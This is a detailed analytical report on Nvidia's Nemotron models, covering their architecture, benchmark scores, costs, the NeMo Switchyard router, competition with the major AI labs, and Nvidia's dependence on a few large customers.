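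Google publishes its Gemma models on Hugging Face and also designs TPUs, which compete with Nvidia's GPUs. If Hugging Face's owner welcomed Gemma but was slow to support TPUs, that would help Google's models but hurt its chips. Chinese labs that work with Huawei have a similar problem, since many developers outside China find the labs' models, along with the instructions for Huawei's Ascend chips, on Hugging Face.

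Open-source developers had a mixed rather than hostile reaction, according to Artificial Studio, which attributes this to the detail of Huang's promises. Several analysts expect AMD, Intel and the hyperscalers to respond by funding other sites. noze, which builds private AI systems from open models, advises companies to keep local copies of the models they depend on, record the exact version and verify the files. This was sensible before the sale too, since any website can fail or remove a file. Local copies also make it easier for companies to leave Hugging Face, which gives Nvidia a stronger reason to keep the site neutral.

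## How good are Nvidia's models?

Nvidia's language models are unusually fast, but by December 2026 they were well behind the best models in ability. Nvidia often uses the word "frontier", as in the "frontier accuracy" it promises for Nemotron 4 Super. The word can mean close to the best of all models, or only to the best open ones. Nemotron 3 Ultra, the largest Nemotron available to download, has never been close to the best of all models. It was fairly close to the best open models when Nvidia released it in June 2026, but newer Chinese open models are far better.

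### What makes them fast

A language model is a stack of layers, each of which adjusts the numbers that represent the text and passes them to the next. Nemotron 3 Super has 88 layers and Ultra has 108. Both models combine mixture-of-experts, Mamba and attention layers.

The mixture-of-experts layers hold most of the parameters. In each of them, a router scores 512 blocks, or experts, and runs the best 22 on the current token. According to the paper *Nemotron 3 Super*, the model has 120.6 billion parameters but uses only 12.7 billion per token, so the arithmetic costs about a tenth of what it would if every parameter took part. (WIRED gave the total as 128 billion. The released files hold 123.6 billion because they include an extra layer for predicting several tokens ahead.)

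Nvidia's version of these layers, LatentMoE, reduces the computing resources each expert needs. Super represents a token as a list of 4,096 numbers, and in a conventional design every chosen expert processes the whole list. Longer lists mean larger experts to fetch from memory and more data to send between chips. LatentMoE compresses the list to 1,024 numbers, runs the experts on the shorter list, combines their results and expands the combined result back to 4,096 numbers.

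Each expert then takes about a quarter of the computing resources to run, and Nvidia uses the saving to have four times as many. By the paper's formula, running 22 experts out of 512 takes roughly the same resources as running five or six out of 128 in a conventional layer. There are about 5 billion ways to choose six experts from 128, but about 10<sup>38</sup> ways to choose 22 from 512, so the model can match its experts to each token far more finely. LatentMoE therefore improves accuracy for a given amount of computing resources more than it improves speed. If the list is shortened too far, it no longer holds enough information and the model's quality collapses.

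The Mamba layers matter most for long texts. An attention layer stores a record of every earlier token, and the chip has to read the whole record again for each new one. In Super, the record takes 512 numbers per token in each attention layer. A Mamba layer keeps one running summary of about a million numbers, however long the text is. The attention record is smaller than the summary up to about 2,000 tokens, but at a million tokens it is nearly 500 times as large.

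A summary of fixed size can lose details, such as a name that appeared once 300,000 tokens earlier. Nvidia therefore keeps a few attention layers, spaced throughout the model, that can still look up the exact passage.

The last technique, multi-token prediction, trains the small extra part of the model that drafts tokens for speculative decoding. Wrong drafts waste some computing but don't end up in the answer. In Nvidia's test with drafts of seven tokens, Super accepted 3.45 of them on average, compared with 2.70 for the older DeepSeek-R1 and 3.33 for Qwen3-Next. It did best on multilingual text, at 4.05, and worst on role-play, at 2.82, presumably because fiction is harder to predict. Nvidia also found that training a model to predict several tokens ahead makes it slightly more accurate.

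A model's ability to do long tasks depends more on post-training than on any of this. For Super, Nvidia used two Chinese open models, DeepSeek-V3.2 and GLM-4.7, to generate 1.5 million examples of tool use. It then ran reinforcement learning in 21 environments at once, because training on one alone made the model much worse at other things. For Ultra, Nvidia trained more than ten specialist models as teachers. Ultra attempted tasks itself, and Nvidia trained it to choose each token more like the relevant teacher would.

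### Nvidia's own measurements

Nvidia compared Super with two open-weight models of similar size, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B and Alibaba's Qwen3.5-122B. Some of the results, in percent:

| Test | What it involves | Nemotron 3 Super | Qwen3.5-122B | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | General knowledge | 83.7 | 86.7 | 81.0 |
| GPQA, without tools | Advanced science questions | 79.2 | 86.6 | 80.1 |
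| SWE-Bench (OpenHands) | Repairing real software | 60.5 | 66.4 | 41.9 |
| TauBench V2, average | Customer service with tools | 61.2 | 74.5 | 61.0 |
| RULER, 1 million tokens | Finding and tracking facts in a very long text | 91.6 | 91.3 | 22.3 |
| AA-LCR | Reasoning over long documents | 58.3 | 66.9 | 51.0 |

Nvidia calls the three models comparable, which overstates how well its own model, Super, performs. Super beats GPT-OSS on most of these tests but loses to Qwen on all except RULER, where the two are level. The largest gap is in customer service, one of the jobs Nvidia recommends the Nemotron models for.

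The RULER scores are the best evidence that replacing most of the attention layers did no harm. Super's score fell only from 96.8 at 256,000 tokens to 91.6 at a million. GPT-OSS did badly, but OpenAI built it for much shorter texts. Qwen did just as well as Super, so other designs can also recall information accurately from long texts, but Nvidia's needs less computation to process them.

Nvidia reports that its model has up to 2.2 times the throughput of GPT-OSS and 7.5 times that of Qwen. All three ran on B200 chips, reading 8,000 tokens and writing 64,000. The comparison with GPT-OSS is reasonably fair, since GPT-OSS used its own 4-bit weights. But Qwen ran with 16-bit weights, which take up more than three times as much memory as NVFP4, Nvidia's 4-bit format. The gap would probably be much smaller with a 4-bit version of Qwen.

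For Ultra, which has 550 billion parameters and uses 55 billion per token, the paper *Nemotron 3 Ultra* compares throughput with three Chinese models:

| Competing model | Total / active parameters | Ultra's throughput relative to it |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 754 billion / 40 billion | 5.9 times |
| Kimi K2.6 | 1 trillion / 32 billion | 4.8 times |
| Qwen3.5 | 397 billion / 17 billion | 1.6 times |

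The common claim that Ultra is "five times faster" is about right for Kimi and GLM but far too high for Qwen. Ultra uses more parameters per token than any of the three, so its speed advantage must come from the Mamba layers, multi-token prediction and the software rather than from less arithmetic in the experts. All four models ran in NVFP4, but only Ultra benefited from Nvidia's own TensorRT-LLM.

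The workload also favours Nvidia, because the Mamba layers save more as the text gets longer, and an answer of 64,000 tokens is about half a novel. Agents, by contrast, often read a great deal and write little. According to Nvidia's own blog post on *Nemotron 3 Super*, systems of several agents generate up to 15 times as many tokens as a chat because they resend the full history at every step. A company running such agents would need to test the models on its own traffic to know whether to expect a fivefold gain.

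Throughput counts the tokens a machine produces for all its users, which determines the operator's cost. A machine can have high throughput and still answer each user slowly.

### What outside testers found in the spring and summer

Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, combines several tests into a score called the Intelligence Index. Artificial Analysis (2026) gave Super 36 points in March, 17 more than the previous model of that name. *Open-Source Speed Demon*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, lists Qwen3.5-122B at 42 on the same index, which places it above Super, as in Nvidia's own table. The article also lists Super's output speed as about 442 tokens a second, against 278 for GPT-OSS-120B. That makes Super 1.6 times as fast, a smaller lead than the 2.2 times Nvidia reports, but Nvidia's figure is for throughput, which needn't match output speed.

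Ultra did better: Artificial Analysis' *NVIDIA Nemotron 3 Ultra released* (2026) gave it 47.7, ahead of the next American open-weight models, Google's Gemma 4 31B (39.2), Super (36.0) and GPT-OSS-120B (33.3). The leading open model, the Chinese Kimi K2.6, had 53.9. The leader overall at the time, Anthropic's closed Opus 4.8, had 61, according to The Decoder's *Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra becomes the smartest open US model*. Ultra led the other American open-weight models by a wide margin on agentic tasks, but Gemma, with about an eighteenth of its parameters, scored about a point higher on Artificial Analysis' Coding Index, which combines Terminal-Bench Hard and SciCode.

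Artificial Analysis did this work in partnership with Nvidia before the release, so it is less independent than an ordinary outside test. Vals AI reached a similar result in *NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra evaluated across our benchmark suite* (2026), ranking Ultra fifth among open-weight models overall. Ultra came third on tax questions and fourth on command-line tasks.

Artificial Analysis also tested how much Ultra's speed helps someone waiting for a result. It gave each model the same command-line tasks with a limit of 10, 20, 50 or 100 steps, told the model the limit in advance, and estimated how long each task took. Ultra was the fastest at every limit, and no other model scored higher in the same time.

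That test used an early installation at BlackBox AI, which served Ultra at more than 400 tokens a second. Ordinary customers get about 183 tokens a second, according to *Nvidia's Nemotron Goes Big*, also from DeepLearning.AI.

### The ranking in December 2026

On October 27, 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced the index with a much harder version. Knowledge work, coding, science and general questions each count for a quarter of the score. Tests with private questions or answers make up 60% of the total, so developers can't easily train for them. Scores from different versions aren't comparable. For example, Super's score fell from 36 in March to 26 in August, although the model hadn't changed.

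The table combines the October scores of the leading models with later scores for Nvidia's.

| Model | Developer | Weights | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | Closed | 58 |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | Closed | 57 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | Closed | 50 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot | Promised by November 4 | 46 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | DeepSeek | Open | 32 |
| GLM-5.3 | Zhipu | Open | 32 |
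| Median large open-weight model | | Open | 24 |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | Nvidia | Open | 12 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | Nvidia | Open | 6 |

*Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线* (杨, 2026) gives the date for Kimi's weights. Ultra's score is from Artificial Analysis' *Nemotron 3 Ultra 550B A55B*, and Lightning's is from its *Nemotron 3.5 Lightning*, which gives a median of 8 for models of that size. Artificial Analysis has revised a few of the tests since October, so a difference of a point or two means little, but the 20-point gap between Ultra and the best Chinese models with released weights is substantial. MiniCPM5, with only 15 billion parameters, scored 11 in December, almost the same as Ultra.

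The individual tests show where Ultra falls short:

| Test | Nemotron 3 Ultra | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Best model in October |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierCode 2.0 (software changes good enough to accept) | 1.1% | 25.5% | 46% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (command-line tasks) | 0.5% | 67% | 67% |
| Terminal-Bench-Science (research tasks) | 0.0% | 34% | 63% |
| CritPt v2, hard subset (research physics) | 15.0% | 45% | 72% |
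| HLE-Diamond (expert questions) | 8.5% | 37% | 68% |

Ultra does well on one part of the index, which measures how rarely a model gives a false answer when it doesn't know the right one. Under the October weights, this part counts for only 5% of the index, but Ultra's 77% score on it contributes almost 4 of the model's 12 points. Avoiding false answers is useful in a business tool, but a model can score well on this measure by declining to answer.

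Ultra does much better on older tests. It scores 86.7% on GPQA and 53.9% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, an earlier edition of the test on which it now gets 0.5%. Much of the drop is because the new tests are harder, but some of it may be due to Nvidia's training data. Nvidia's engineers generated practice questions modelled on the training portions of many public benchmarks, leaving out the test portions. In a trial on an earlier model, adding this material raised the GPQA score from 30.8 to 41.9. The practice is legitimate, and Nvidia disclosed it, but a model trained on a type of question will do better on that type than on unfamiliar work.

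Ultra has kept its speed advantage, taking 4.7 minutes per task on the current index compared with a median of 14.2 for large open-weight models. This is partly because it generates fewer tokens, 60.9 million for the whole index against a median of 106 million. It fails most of the hard tasks, so it may use fewer tokens partly because it stops early.

Its lead over other American open models is also less certain than it was in June. In August, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave Meta's small model Muse Glimmer 35 points, 9 more than Super. In June, Ultra led Super by about 12 points on a different version of the index, so Muse Glimmer may have come close to Ultra despite being much smaller.

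### The Nemotron 3.5 models

Ultra may no longer be Nvidia's best model. On October 15, 2026, Nvidia released Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, which has 120 billion parameters, uses 12 billion of them per token, and handles images, documents and video as well as text. *Nvidia expands Nemotron LLM family with hyper-efficient models for agentic systems* (Dotson, 2026) reports Nvidia's claim that the model is about as capable as the company's largest reasoning models at a fifth of the size. Nvidia trained it on about 26 trillion tokens and used 100 reinforcement-learning environments, nearly five times as many as for the previous Super. If it only matches Ultra, it would still be far behind DeepSeek and GLM on the current index.

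The basic design hasn't changed. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (Jhunjhunwala, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes a mixture-of-experts model with Mamba and attention layers. Lightning, the small model from August, scored 24 on that month's index, the same as GPT-OSS-120B and 9 points more than Nemotron 3 Nano. Qwen3.6 35B, which is a similar size, scored 32. Lightning's appeal was its speed, nearly 670 output tokens a second in a test before its release.

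NVIDIA (2026) advertises up to five times the throughput of similar open models for Super VL, but its chart compares output speed with only one competitor, Inkling Small, at 100,000 tokens of input. Super VL produced more than 600 tokens a second in that test, running on a service from the cloud company Baseten. The long input makes the test closer to real agent work than the one Nvidia used for Ultra, but a comparison with one competitor is weak evidence for a claim about similar open models in general.

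Nvidia also made Bolt, a 74-billion-parameter version for personal computers. It uses about 2 bits per parameter, or roughly 18.5 GB in total, so it fits on a graphics card with 24 GB of memory.

### Who uses them

Outsiders can see only part of Nemotron's use, because companies that run it on their own servers leave no public record. Artificial Analysis lists four companies that sell access to Ultra and three that sell access to Super. Perplexity offers Ultra to its paying subscribers. Customers can therefore choose between suppliers, but this availability is weak evidence of how much people use the models.

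Adapted versions are better evidence, because making them takes time and money. Nvidia says Scale AI, the finance company Ramp and the AI lab AI21 have post-trained Super VL for specialised jobs. The reported gains include 40 times lower inference cost, 10 times lower latency and 40% higher accuracy. Nvidia chose these examples, so they show what a successful project can achieve rather than what a typical customer should expect. Other developers have adapted Nemotron for languages that large labs tend to neglect, such as Welsh in the case of Jupiter-N.

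These uses fit the models' strengths. A company that sorts a million invoices a month needs a model that is fast, runs on the company's own machines and becomes accurate enough at that one job after post-training. It doesn't need the model to do research physics, so the low index score matters much less to it than to a company that wants an agent to write software unsupervised.

### What Nvidia promises next

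Nemotron 4 Super, due in early 2027, will have a new architecture. Nvidia says in its summary of the announcement that the model generates tokens five times faster, but doesn't say which model it is faster than. IT之家's *英伟达发布Nemotron 4 Super开源模型* (2026) reports that the figure is a maximum, for coding, mathematics and multilingual tests, and that Ultra and Lightning versions will follow. Nvidia plans to release Nemotron 3.5 Decision in mid-December 2026, an 8-billion-parameter model for quick choices such as which customer requests to pass to a larger model or a person.

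Nvidia is also working on a Nemotron 4 model with about a trillion parameters, according to a Korean report by 박 that draws on The Information. Its weights would take up more than 560 GB in NVFP4. Size alone won't put Nvidia ahead, since Kimi K2.6 already had a trillion parameters in June 2026. The new model would have to do far better than Ultra on long, unfamiliar tasks to match even the best open models.

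## Do the models compete with OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta?

Nvidia says Nemotron isn't meant to compete with the AI labs that use its chips. But the models do compete with the labs for some kinds of work, mainly routine steps in coding tools and business software. They hardly compete for people who want a chatbot. There is little public evidence that the labs have lost much revenue to Nemotron so far, and its poor results on hard tasks are a likely reason.

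### Nvidia's answer

In October 2025, Kari Briski told Kantrowitz that Nemotron was not meant to compete with the big labs. "We are not going for AGI," she said, referring to artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. She thought enough other companies were already trying to build it.

Nvidia says its role is to help companies and countries build AI for themselves. In August 2026, after The Information reported details of Nemotron 4, Briski said in an emailed statement that "every company and every country needs accessible frontier open models". According to BNN Bloomberg's *Nvidia building 1-trillion-parameter Nemotron 4 to rival open AI models* (2026), she added that open models strengthen security and give users a foundation they can rely on from one generation to the next. Nvidia reportedly wants Nemotron 4 to match the best open models,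 but 박 writes that it does not aim to beat the best closed models from OpenAI or Anthropic.

Huang expects both proprietary and open models to grow. "Proprietary versus open is not a thing. It's proprietary and open," he told Nvidia's GTC conference in March 2026, as quoted by Briski in *The Future of AI Is Open and Proprietary*. In a meeting with analysts that week, he predicted that the whole IT industry would become "resellers of OpenAI and Anthropic" and combine those companies' models with open ones.

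In September Huang said that open models already drove half of Nvidia's business, according to 虎嗅网's *英伟达129亿美元收购Hugging Face，交易预计2027年完成* (2026). Outsiders can't check this from Nvidia's accounts. The half presumably includes chips that run other developers' open models, including Chinese ones, so it is weak evidence about Nemotron. If Huang is roughly right, though, Nvidia has about as much to gain from open models as from closed ones.

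None of these answers rules out competition, since a company can compete for ordinary users without trying to build the most advanced model. Briski's remark about AGI also predates Nemotron 3, and Nvidia has since become more ambitious. In March 2026 Huang said that Nemotron didn't have to be "absolutely the world's best" but did have to be near the frontier. He went further in his keynote that week, saying that Nvidia was already "at the frontier of every single domain of AI models", according to The Next Platform's *The Open Agentic AI World According To Nvidia*.

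### The opposing view

Constellation Research's *Nvidia GTC 2026* (2026), an analyst's report on the conference, concludes that Nvidia "is competing with the big proprietary LLM providers", which spend heavily on Nvidia's newest systems. The analyst also thinks the United States needs open models and that Nemotron is the only serious American candidate, which is a little unfair to Google's Gemma and OpenAI's GPT-OSS.

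Supporters of this view can point out that chatbots are only part of the labs' business. OpenAI and Anthropic also sell coding agents and charge other companies for every token those companies' software reads or writes. Nvidia is aiming at the same work. When it announced Nemotron 4 Super in December 2026, it named coding and "enterprise knowledge work" as the model's main uses.

Nvidia's marketing also encourages companies to depend less on the labs. It presented its December models with the slogan "own your own intelligence", according to *Nvidia debuts new AI models at GTC Washington, including Nemotron 4 Super* (Martindale, 2026), whereas companies that buy tokens from a lab are in effect renting it. Huang had made a similar case in July, arguing publicly that the United States should support open models as well as the largest closed systems. *Jensen Huang's open-source push signals a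 fight* (Liang, 2026) connected his argument with a debate in Silicon Valley over whether AI would reward wide adoption or concentrated control and pricing power.

A free model can also reduce a lab's revenue from customers it keeps. A software company that can credibly threaten to move its routine work to Nemotron may get a discount from the lab and stay.

### Five markets compared

Nvidia can earn money from chips in all five markets below. The third column lists who else gets paid when a customer uses Nemotron. An API lets one company's software send requests to a model on another company's servers.

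| Market | What Nvidia offers | Who else earns money | Labs selling something similar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer chat | Models, but no popular chatbot | Perplexity, through subscriptions | OpenAI, Anthropic; Meta has a free assistant |
| Model access by API | A free trial service, and weights that others can host | Hosting and cloud companies | OpenAI, Anthropic |
| Coding | Models trained to work with open coding agents | Makers of coding tools, and hosting companies | OpenAI, Anthropic |
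| Enterprise agents | Models, training tools and routing software | Business software companies and consultancies | OpenAI, Anthropic |
| Models for one industry | Models, training data and recipes | Specialist companies and post-training services | OpenAI, Anthropic, but without giving customers the weights |

Nvidia is barely present in consumer chat. People can talk to Nemotron 3 Ultra through a Perplexity Pro subscription, but Perplexity owns the product and collects the fee.

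Competition is more direct in API access. According to Nvidia, its free service handled about 137 million calls to the four main Nemotron 3 models in the 30 days to August 2026, including 65 million to Super and 52 million to Ultra. But Nvidia designed these models for agents that make thousands of calls in a single job. At 1,000 calls per job, the total would be only about 137,000 jobs a month.

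The calls also cost nothing, and Nvidia offers the service for Super under what it calls trial terms. Developers who experiment on it might not have paid a lab for the same work. For paid use, Nvidia refers customers to 18 hosting companies, including Baseten, CoreWeave and Together AI, which charge by usage and keep the money. Amazon, Google and Microsoft also offer Nemotron on their clouds. Amazon sells access to both Nemotron and Claude through its Bedrock service, so it gets paid whichever model the customer picks.

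Nvidia comes closest to charging for Nemotron with the licence for NIM, its optional inference software. In the cloud, the licence costs $1 per GPU-hour on top of the price of the machine.

Nvidia supplies a model for coding but leaves the finished product to others. A coding agent needs a "harness", the software that lets a model open files, run commands and see the results. Nvidia post-trained Ultra to work with several open harnesses, including OpenHands and OpenCode. A programmer can combine one of them with Ultra to get a rough equivalent of the labs' coding agents. Few professionals would use it for difficult work, since Ultra does very badly on the newest coding tests. Nemotron is better suited to narrower jobs, such as checking other people's code for common mistakes. CodeRabbit, which sells automated code review, is adapting Nemotron 3.5 Lightning for this.

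Nvidia and the labs probably overlap most in enterprise agents. *NVIDIA Open Models Advance Europe’s Sovereign Intelligence Across Industries* (Briski, 2026) names SAP, Salesforce, Shopify, Accenture and EY among the companies using Nemotron's models and data to build their own models and agents. Huang expects companies like these to resell OpenAI and Anthropic. A business software company that adds an agent to its product has to pay for the tokens, and the agent may do the same few tasks millions of times, so the company has a strong reason to look for a cheaper model that does those tasks well enough.

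Nvidia's models compete less with closed models in the market for models adapted to one industry, because some customers there insist on keeping the weights. Palantir, a data-analysis company that works for the US government, is building Nemotron into systems with no connection to outside networks. US agencies run their adapted versions on their own machines and keep the weights. A lab that sells only closed models can't offer this, so some of this work would not have gone to Anthropic even if Nemotron didn't exist.

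Other companies earn money by adapting the models. Scale AI's *Scale and NVIDIA Make Open Models Mission-Ready* (2026) advertises a service that post-trains open models such as Nemotron for businesses and government agencies, including a Department of War customer that wanted to speed up intelligence work. Harvey, which sells AI to law firms, is adapting Lightning for legal work.

### OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta

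Nvidia's Nemotron models could hurt the three labs to different degrees. OpenAI sells closed models but also publishes free open-weight ones, called GPT-OSS. It loses revenue when a customer replaces one of its paid models with Nemotron, but it loses only some influence when a developer switches from GPT-OSS.

In March 2026, The Decoder described GPT-OSS as much weaker than OpenAI's paid models. This limits how much GPT-OSS can hurt OpenAI's own sales. It also suggests that OpenAI doesn't see a free model of that quality as much of a threat, and Nemotron 3 Super is only somewhat better than GPT-OSS-120B.

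Anthropic had no open-weight models as of March 2026. It depends heavily on coding and business customers, so Nvidia's choice of markets affects it more than it affects OpenAI or Meta. But Anthropic had the highest-scoring model on Artificial Analysis's index in October, and customers who need that level of ability can't get it from Nemotron. Anthropic's smaller, cheaper models face more competition from Nemotron. Super was about as capable when Nvidia released it in March as Claude 4.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from the previous year.

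Meta led open-model development for several years with Llama. By March 2026, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had signalled that future models might not be fully open. But Meta has published the small open model Muse Glimmer, which outscored Super in August. It now seems to decide for each model whether to make it open.

Meta has the least revenue at stake because it makes its money from advertising. It competes with Nvidia mostly over which company's models developers build on. If Meta publishes fewer models, Nvidia will be filling a gap that Meta chose to leave rather than pushing Meta out.

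Public comments by the three labs about Nemotron are hard to find. They may not consider it a serious competitor, or they may be keeping any complaints private because they need Nvidia's chips.

### What one task costs

Nemotron costs far less per token than the best closed models. *Nvidia's Nemotron Goes Big* gives Ultra's median price as $0.60 per million input tokens and $2.60 per million output tokens. Anthropic's Fable 5 cost $50 per million output tokens in July 2026, according to Fortune. Anthropic has usually charged a fifth as much for input as for output, so the example below assumes an input price of $10 per million tokens.

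Suppose an agent has to fix a fault in a program. It reads 200,000 tokens of code and test results and writes 10,000 tokens.

| | Nemotron 3 Ultra | Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Reading 200,000 tokens | $0.12 | $2.00 |
| Writing 10,000 tokens | $0.026 | $0.50 |
| Total for one attempt | about $0.15 | $2.50 |

Fable 5 costs about 17 times as much per attempt. But the customer wants a working program, so the cost per success matters more, and that also depends on how often the model succeeds.

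Ultra does fairly well on SWE-bench Verified, an older test of software repair. Nvidia reports that Ultra solves between 65% and 70.4% of the problems, depending on the harness. At 65%, each solved problem would cost about $0.22. Even if Fable 5 solved every problem, it would cost $2.50 for each, more than ten times as much.

On very hard work, the result is the opposite. Ultra succeeded on 1.1% of the FrontierCode 2.0 coding tasks, while the best model in October succeeded on 46%. If each task used as many tokens as in the example, each acceptable change would cost about $13 with Ultra and $5.43 with a closed model that had Fable 5's price and the best model's score.

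The cost of checking the work can also cancel out Nemotron's price advantage. If an engineer spends $15 worth of time reviewing each attempt, successful or not, Ultra costs about $23 per solved problem at a 65% success rate. Fable 5 would cost less than that if it solved more than three-quarters of the problems, and $17.50 per solved problem if it solved all of them.

Nemotron's low price matters most for tasks that the model rarely fails or whose answers a program can check. Sorting invoices and extracting dates from contracts often meet one of these conditions, but redesigning a payment system meets neither.

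The comparison also overstates the price gap for easy work, because the labs sell smaller models that cost much less than Fable 5. A company can use one of those for routine calls without changing suppliers.

### How NeMo Switchyard divides the work

Nvidia has written software that helps companies split a job between cheap and expensive models. Nvidia launched the software, NeMo Switchyard, in August 2026 together with Lightning. Switchyard is an open-source "router" that chooses a model for each step of an agent's work according to rules the developer sets. It can send requests to open or closed models, on the company's own machines or in a cloud.

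For example, an insurance company's AI agent might receive a claim, extract the names and dates, check that all the documents are there, and decide whether the policy covers the damage. The company could configure Switchyard to use a leading closed model for the final decision and Lightning for everything else.

A company can also train a small model to do the routing. CodeRabbit used one of Nvidia's standard recipes to turn Lightning into a "router agent" in about two hours for $85, according to Briski in SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia releases Nemotron 3.5 Lightning and NeMo Switchyard* (2026).

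Whether a router takes work away from closed models depends on what a company used before. When a company has used a closed model for everything, the lab that sells it loses any step the router sends to Nemotron. Adding a router could also bring a lab a new customer, if the company had used only Nemotron. Companies that start with closed models are probably more common, since The Decoder reported in March that Western companies mostly chose them. But a router can also send easy steps to a lab's own cheaper model, so the lab keeps the customer but earns less.

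The lab's loss also depends on how much more work the customer does after the price falls. Suppose a company runs 100 tasks on a closed model for $1,000, with every call costing the same, and then routes 80% of the calls to Nemotron at a seventeenth of the price.

| What the company does | Tasks | Paid to the lab | Paid for Nemotron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses only the closed model | 100 | $1,000 | $0 |
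| Routes 80% of calls, with the same number of tasks | 100 | $200 | $47 |
| Routes 80% of calls and spends the same amount | 405 | $810 | $190 |
| Routes 80% of calls and runs five times as many tasks | 500 | $1,000 | $234 |

If the company has no additional tasks to run, the lab loses 80% of its revenue from that company. If the company spends all its savings on more tasks, the lab loses 19%. The lab breaks even only if the company runs five times as many tasks, which raises the company's total spending by about 23%. Huang's prediction that open and closed models will both grow can therefore come true for the whole market even if routing reduces a lab's revenue from many of its existing customers.

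Ten companies and projects, including Cognition, LangChain, Ramp and Siemens, have integrated Switchyard. Nvidia warns that this doesn't make them Nemotron users, since the router can send work to any model. Nvidia has not published figures on how much work Switchyard moves from closed models to open ones.

### Has anyone replaced a closed model?

Lila Sciences, a company that runs automated laboratories, adapted Nemotron 3.5 Super VL to design recipes for quantum dots, tiny semiconductor crystals whose colour depends on their size. The adapted model reached 61% accuracy and beat OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at a far lower inference cost, according to *NVIDIA Nemotron for Science* (2026), a summary of an Nvidia press release by the investor site 24/7 Wall St.

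The summary leaves out who ran the test, GPT-6 Astra's score, and how many recipes the models had to design. Lila probably ran the test, since it built the adapted model, but this is a guess. Lila isn't a neutral judge. Nvidia's *From Materials Simulation to Experimental Astronomy* describes it as a user of the "full NVIDIA stack" and reports that Nvidia's software made some of its training and simulations six times faster.

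The result is still plausible. Lila Sciences' *Building the agent-driven era of science with NVIDIA BioNeMo agent toolkit* (2026) explains that the company post-trains models, including Nemotron 3, on data from its own experiments. GPT-6 Astra had presumably never seen most of this data. A small model trained on thousands of relevant experiments can outperform a much more capable one that has to rely on general chemistry.

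Lila's result shows that an adapted Nemotron can do one valuable job better and more cheaply than a leading closed model. But OpenAI may not have lost a sale, because neither company has said that Lila used to pay OpenAI for this work. The same is true of the other scientific users that Nvidia names, such as Terray Therapeutics and Argonne National Laboratory. Some of them may be using Nemotron for work they had never done with any language model.

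LangChain, a member of the Nemotron Coalition, reports that Ultra cost a tenth as much per run as leading closed models. LangChain had tuned its own harness for Ultra without retraining the model, which may have given Ultra an advantage. Even so, the tenfold difference it reports is smaller than the seventeenfold difference in price in the earlier example, and would attract any company with a large bill for routine work.

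Perplexity's router sends some work to adapted open models such as Ultra, while the company continues to buy access to closed ones. Its chief executive, Aravind Srinivas, said at GTC that customers want a "multi-model" system and shouldn't have to know which model is good at what. This weakens the labs' position somewhat even if they keep Perplexity as a customer, because if users don't know which model answered them, few will notice when Perplexity switches models.

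Nvidia even recommends using a closed model to help train Nemotron. In a guide to adapting Super VL to predict how the body breaks down drugs, Nvidia (2026) reports that training on worked examples improved accuracy by 12% and reinforcement learning improved it by a further 17%. Before the reinforcement learning, researchers can ask a stronger "teacher" model, such as Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5, to write out its reasoning on sample problems, and then train Nemotron to imitate that reasoning.

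A researcher who trains Nemotron on sample answers from Claude pays Anthropic for those answers. After training, Nemotron can handle the everyday questions, and the researcher may never need Claude for that job again. Anthropic may therefore lose more in later sales than it made from the sample answers. Customers are hard to classify as using one model or both, because the same customer can move from one group to the other within a few weeks.

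Download figures are also inconclusive. Nvidia counted about 19 million downloads of the 50 most popular Nemotron versions in the 30 days to August 2026. In April it had reported more than 50 million for the previous year, so interest has probably grown quickly. But an automated system may download the same model many times, and a developer may test a model once and delete it.

Nemotron also gets some of its users from other open models. In July DeepSeek's V4 cost about a third as much as Ultra per output token, and the best Chinese models are more capable. A company that wanted only cheap tokens could already have left the closed labs for a Chinese model. Nemotron matters more to the closed labs when a customer refuses to use Chinese models, as many American government agencies and their contractors do. Without Nemotron, these customers would choose between a closed model and a few American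 or European open ones.

The known cases mostly involve companies that use Nemotron alongside closed models or for specialised work. They are weak evidence of how much Nemotron is replacing closed models overall, because a company that moves its invoice processing from Claude to Nemotron has no reason to announce it. The labs would notice such switches through slower growth in simple, high-volume requests or more customers asking for discounts. They would probably notice sooner if Nemotron 4 is much better at coding, since programmers already use tools that let them switch models in minutes.

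## How far do Nvidia and the AI labs depend on each other?

Nvidia and the leading AI labs depend heavily on each other, so neither side can easily punish the other. A handful of companies account for much of Nvidia's revenue, and the biggest of them are designing or buying alternatives to its chips. The labs still need Nvidia's hardware, and OpenAI now also needs Nvidia's credit to rent a data centre. The labs began looking for other suppliers well before Nvidia's Nemotron models were good enough to worry them.

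### Who pays Nvidia?

Nvidia reported that one direct customer accounted for 22% of its revenue in fiscal 2026 and another for 14%. Direct customers are companies that buy from Nvidia itself. Nvidia discloses the largest ones' shares of revenue but not their names.

| Period | Direct customers with at least 10% of revenue | Combined share |
|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 2024 | 13% | 13% |
| Fiscal 2025 | 12%, 11%, 11% | 34% |
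| Fiscal 2026 | 22%, 14% | 36% |
| First half of fiscal 2027 | 16%, 15%, 13% | 44% |

These shares are based on who places the orders, so they can make Nvidia look more or less dependent on a few users than it is. If a Taiwanese manufacturer builds $10 billion of servers each for Microsoft, Meta and CoreWeave, Nvidia's accounts would show one customer worth $30 billion, although three companies decided separately to buy. If OpenAI rents $10 billion of Nvidia hardware from each of three cloud companies, the accounts would show three customers, although OpenAI alone could withdraw all $30 billion of demand.

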